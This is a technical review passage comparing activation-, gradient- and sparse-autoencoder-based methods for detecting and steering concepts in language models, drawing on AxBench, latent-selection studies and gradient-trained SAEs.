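where ΔP⁺ is the rise in the target word's average probability after a push towards the concept, and ΔP⁻ is the fall after a push away from it. For example, suppose one push raises "she" from 0.10 to 0.40 where "he" was correct, and the opposite push lowers "she" from 0.60 to 0.50 where "she" was correct. The score is (0.30 + 0.10)/2 = 0.20.

Each push was tested at 31 strengths, excluding strengths that lowered 1/(1 + loss) by more than 1% on neutral text. A model with a loss of 3, for example, could rise to a loss of about 3.04.

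### Activations detect, gradients intervene

Across all models and tasks, the contrastive mean of activations was best at detection, and the contrastive mean of parameter gradients was best at intervention. Intervening with activation gradients had about twice the effect of intervening with activations, although both methods add a vector to the same residual stream. So editing weights doesn't explain most of the advantage of gradients. The learned estimator usually made detection worse. It improved intervention for activations, but not consistently for gradients.

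Drechsel and Herbold give detailed scores for five of the models and eight of the tasks. Averaging them gives:

| Direction | Detection | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive mean of activations | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Contrastive mean of activation gradients | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Contrastive mean of parameter gradients | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| Best-matching SAE latent | 0.81 | 0.05 |

Over the full set, the SAE latents had the lowest intervention score, at 0.050, but on this subset they tied with activations. Scores also differed widely between tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, the SAE latents scored 0.28 on gender and the contrastive mean of activations only 0.02. On completing a sentence with the right name, the SAE latents scored 0.04, the contrastive mean 0.14 and parameter gradients 0.31. None of the four methods scored above 0.02 at changing the language of the next word in any of the five models.

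The advantage of activation gradients over activations depends on how the layer is chosen. For each concept, Drechsel and Herbold used whichever layer gave the best detection on separate validation examples, or all layers together if that was better. Using the best single layer instead of all layers raised the average intervention score of activation gradients by 0.072 and lowered that of activations by 0.028. When both methods used all layers, the difference largely disappeared, while parameter gradients still scored higher. The best layer for detecting a concept is often not the best one for changing it, so choosing layers by detection may have lowered the scores of activations.

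The intervention score also favours gradient methods, because it measures the probability of one word and the gradients come from the loss on that same word. The score doesn't show whether making "she" more likely would keep the rest of a story consistent.

Combining the signals didn't remove the trade-off. A hybrid that reads activations and writes along parameter gradients generally beat the other versions of the one-latent network but didn't consistently beat the simple averages.

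### Why the comparison with SAEs is unequal

The activation just before "he" or "she" is the same whichever word follows, so activation methods have to use the activation at the word itself. But an intervention has to act before the model predicts the word, and only the gradient methods take their signal from that earlier position.

This affects SAEs too. A latent that responds to "he" after the model has read it may have little to do with predicting "he". When Drechsel and Herbold chose latents from the activation just before the word, the average intervention score rose from 0.050 to 0.075 and detection got worse in all ten models. The gain was large in Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek model derived from it, but Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B showed none. So token position explains some of the gap but not most of it. Using up to 128 latents per concept made little difference.

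The other methods use labelled examples to build a direction for the concept, but an SAE's dictionary is already fixed, so the examples can only help to choose a latent. If the dictionary splits the concept or lacks it, no choice will be good. The selection rule also favoured latents that were active on the concept and inactive elsewhere, without checking how they affected the output. The test is informative for someone who already knows which concept to control, but it doesn't measure an SAE's main advantage, which is that it can suggest concepts nobody thought to label.

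### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering on longer text and included PCA. It took 500 concepts from the automatic labels of Gemma Scope latents, and for each one, a language model wrote responses that contained it. Every supervised method had 144 training examples per concept, half of which contained the concept. The tests used two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

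For steering, a judge model gave each response three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the overall score 0. The detection column gives the AUC.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
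| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| PC1 | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Difference in means is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. It beat SAEs at both detection and steering, but telling the model to include the concept steered it far better than either method. The best steering direction in the benchmark came from ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced. ReFT-r1 trains one direction to detect the concept and to make the example responses more likely. It scored 0.938 for detection and 0.543 for steering.

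PCA did badly, but the test made that likely. Wu and colleagues computed the first principal component from only the examples that contained the concept, after subtracting their average, which removes what those examples have in common. This can't be the only reason PCA did badly, because they found no significant difference when they included the other examples. But they also tried only one principal component per concept, while the SAE latents came from a dictionary of thousands. Searching both directions of all the principal components would have been a fairer comparison.

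Between the two SAE rows, using labelled examples to choose the latent raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, so the latents' poor detection was mostly due to bad labels. But steering got slightly worse, which means a latent's ability to detect a concept was a poor guide to its effect on the model's behaviour.

The linear probe has the same problem in a stronger form. For example, suppose activations with and without a concept differ by 1 in each of two entries. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in the first entry and 0.1 in the second, and later layers use only the first entry.

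| Direction | Separation, in standard deviations | Effect of a unit push |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, (0.01, 1) | 10 | 0.01 |
| Difference in means, (0.71, 0.71) | 2 | 0.71 |
| Gradient of the output, (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

The probe relies on the cleaner entry, which the later layers don't use. The gradient contains only what those layers do use, and the difference in means lies between the probe and the gradient. Real activations may differ, but the example shows that one direction may not work well for both detecting a concept and changing the model's behaviour, even when the concept is perfectly linear.

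### Choosing latents by their effect

If many latents have no effect on the output, averaging over all of them will make SAEs look bad at steering even if some work well. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued in 2025 that SAEs steer well with the right latents, and proposed an output score that ranks latents by their effect on the model's predictions.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested another measure of effect. They amplify one latent, run the model, and compare the average log-probability of the k most likely next words before and after. Latents that change this number most, in either direction, are candidates for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three models and scored 100 latents from each with the AxBench procedure:

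| Latents | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in top-k probabilities | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Selecting by the output score raised steering by 71% to 80%, while the new measure at least doubled it in every model. On average, the new measure beat the output score by about 30%. The paper reports an advantage of 52.52%, which doesn't follow from these averages.

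The comparison favours selection for two reasons. First, Wang, Hu and colleagues divided the latents into tiers by their effect, measured how well each tier steered the model, and kept the best tier for each SAE, so some of the gain may come from choosing after seeing the results. Second, removing latents also removes their concepts. The result shows that some latents steer well, but selection doesn't help someone who needs one of the removed concepts.

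*Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ranks latents with gradients instead, without retraining the SAE. It multiplies a latent's coefficient by the derivative of the answer's score with respect to that coefficient, which estimates the effect of setting the latent to zero. The test used an SAE for Gemma 2 9B and reading-comprehension questions that the model had answered correctly. Removing the ten latents with the highest estimates left 51% of the answers exactly right. Removing the ten with the largest average coefficients left 92% exactly right, so the size of a latent's coefficient was a poor guide to its effect on the answers.

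Steering a model to a different answer is evidently much harder than finding the latents its answer depends on. Shu and colleagues replaced a question's most influential latents with those from another question about the same passage, to see if the model would answer the other question instead. When they replaced ten latents, the model's output exactly matched the other answer in 8.0% of cases, compared with 4.6% when they chose latents by coefficient. Replacing more latents gave worse results, probably because it distorted the activations too much.

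### A partial rebuttal of AxBench

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, gave SAEs better labels. They ran Gemma 2 9B on posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". For every latent and tag, they checked how well the share of tokens that activated the latent predicted the tag. They dropped rare tags and latents with a low output score, then kept the 50 best matches. The set-up differed from the original in several ways:

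| | Wu and colleagues | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 500 automatic labels of latents | tags that closely match a latent |
| Layers of Gemma 2 9B | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |
| Intervention | adds a multiple of the direction | fixes the latent's coefficient at one value |
| Choice of strength | 14 options, 5 instructions | 20 options, about 15 instructions |

Fixing a latent's coefficient c at a value α changes the activation by (α − c)v. The change is therefore smaller where the latent is already active, whereas ordinary addition makes the same change everywhere. Jørgensen and Hansen describe the original benchmark as using one strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues report choosing the strength separately for each concept.

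On several forums, the selected latents steered about as well as LoRA, which fine-tunes small matrices added to the model's weights. In the original benchmark, LoRA scored about 0.6 on this model and SAE latents scored 0.14 to 0.19. Prompting still did better. The paper's full title claims that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, but the abstract's description of the work as a partial rebuttal is more accurate.

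Most of the improvement seems to come from the choice of latents and labels. Randomly chosen latents with their usual labels scored about as badly as before. The selected latents scored better than these even with their own usual labels, so better labels don't explain all of the improvement. Dropping the output score made only a modest difference, which suggests that choosing latents that closely match human tags already finds many that affect the output.

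However, the test doesn't show that SAEs beat difference in means, because Jørgensen and Hansen didn't run that method on their new concepts. Those concepts were also probably easier, since they were common topics with a well-matched latent, and prompting scored higher on them too. The original result still applies when someone picks a latent by its label without checking that it works, while the newer one shows what a careful search can find.

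### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

Wang, Hu and colleagues tested whether more interpretable SAEs are also better for steering. Their 90 SAEs covered every combination of five designs, six levels of sparsity and three models. They gave each SAE an average interpretability score from *SAEBench* and an average steering score. The rank correlation between the two scores (Kendall's tau) was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. This means that the more interpretable of two SAEs was also the better one for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

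Even this weak link may partly reflect sparsity. When Wang, Hu and colleagues compared only SAEs with similar sparsity, the average correlation fell to 0.17, and its confidence interval included zero. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active latents per token, and −0.22 among those with about 520. But Jørgensen and Hansen found that sparsity made little difference to steering once they had selected good latents.

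These correlations compare whole SAEs, so they don't show whether the most interpretable latents within a single SAE are also the best for steering. Noise in the interpretability scores would make the measured correlation weaker than the true one.

The correlation between interpretability and the percentage gain from selecting latents was −0.07, effectively zero. Wang, Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that interpretability stops mattering among the most effective latents. But a percentage gain also depends on the starting score, since an SAE that already steers well has less room to improve. Correlating interpretability with the final steering scores would have been a more direct test.

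### Using gradients to train the SAE

Selecting latents can't add a useful direction that the SAE never learned, so Olmo and colleagues use gradients during training. They found that the size of a random change to an activation was a weak guide to its effect on GPT-2's loss, and that changing its direction could alter the effect by up to a thousandfold. Ordinary SAE training, however, penalises all errors of the same size equally.

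Their gradient SAE, or g-SAE, changes how TopK chooses the active latents. Instead of ranking latents by their readings zᵢ, it ranks them by

zᵢ + βzᵢ|vᵢ·g|

where g is the loss gradient at that activation, vᵢ is the latent's writing direction, and β is 100,000. The second term estimates how much removing the latent would change the loss. Suppose one latent has a reading of 3 and a sensitivity |v·g| of 0.00001, and another has a reading of 2 and a sensitivity of 0.00004. Their scores are 3 + 3 = 6 and 2 + 8 = 10. Ordinary TopK with K = 1 would keep the first latent, while the g-SAE keeps the second, with its original coefficient of 2.

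The training loss is still the ordinary reconstruction error, but it updates only the active latents, so the SAE has to rebuild activations from directions that affect the output.

Olmo and colleagues found the words that each latent's direction most favours and measured how much steering along that direction raised those words' probabilities. The average increase was more than five times as large for g-SAE latents as for ordinary TopK latents, and the probabilities of other words rose less. The strongest latents in the two SAEs had similar effects, but the g-SAE's average was higher because fewer of its latents had almost no effect. Three human raters found the two kinds of latent about equally interpretable. With 32 active latents, 34% of g-SAE latents were dead, compared with 43% for TopK.

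These tests used only GPT-2 models and about 14 million training tokens, far fewer than most published SAEs. They measured immediate changes to word probabilities, the kind of effect the gradient predicts, so better steering over whole responses remains to be shown. The design also makes coefficients harder to interpret, because the gradient depends on which word came next. The same activation can therefore have different active latents in two texts that continue differently. Encoding an activation also requires a backward pass through the rest of the model, although Olmo and colleagues found that this added little overhead on GPT-2.

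Attribution-based dictionary learning goes further and puts the gradients into the training loss. A latent's attribution is cᵢ(vᵢ·g), its estimated contribution to the loss. If x̂ is the reconstruction and b the SAE's offset, then

g·(x − b) = c₁(v₁·g) + … + cₖ(vₖ·g) + g·(x − x̂)

The last term is the part of the effect that the SAE misses. Training could favour few large attributions instead of few non-zero coefficients, while keeping this term small.

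That term can't replace the ordinary reconstruction error, however. If g = (1, 0) and x = (2, 5), the reconstructions (2, 0) and (2, 100) both make it zero, though neither is close to x. A few badly predicted tokens could also dominate training because their gradients are long. Olmo and colleagues report that putting gradients in the loss tended to be unstable and require a lot of computation, so they used gradients only to choose the active latents.

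End-to-end SAEs are trained so that their reconstructions preserve the model's output probabilities, rather than using gradients to measure importance. Nevertheless, the latents of these SAEs seem to have less influence than those of standard SAEs, according to Olmo and colleagues. One hypothesis is that end-to-end SAEs preserve the output by using directions outside the region where real activations lie. If so, a reconstruction could produce the right predictions even if its individual latents aren't good directions for steering.
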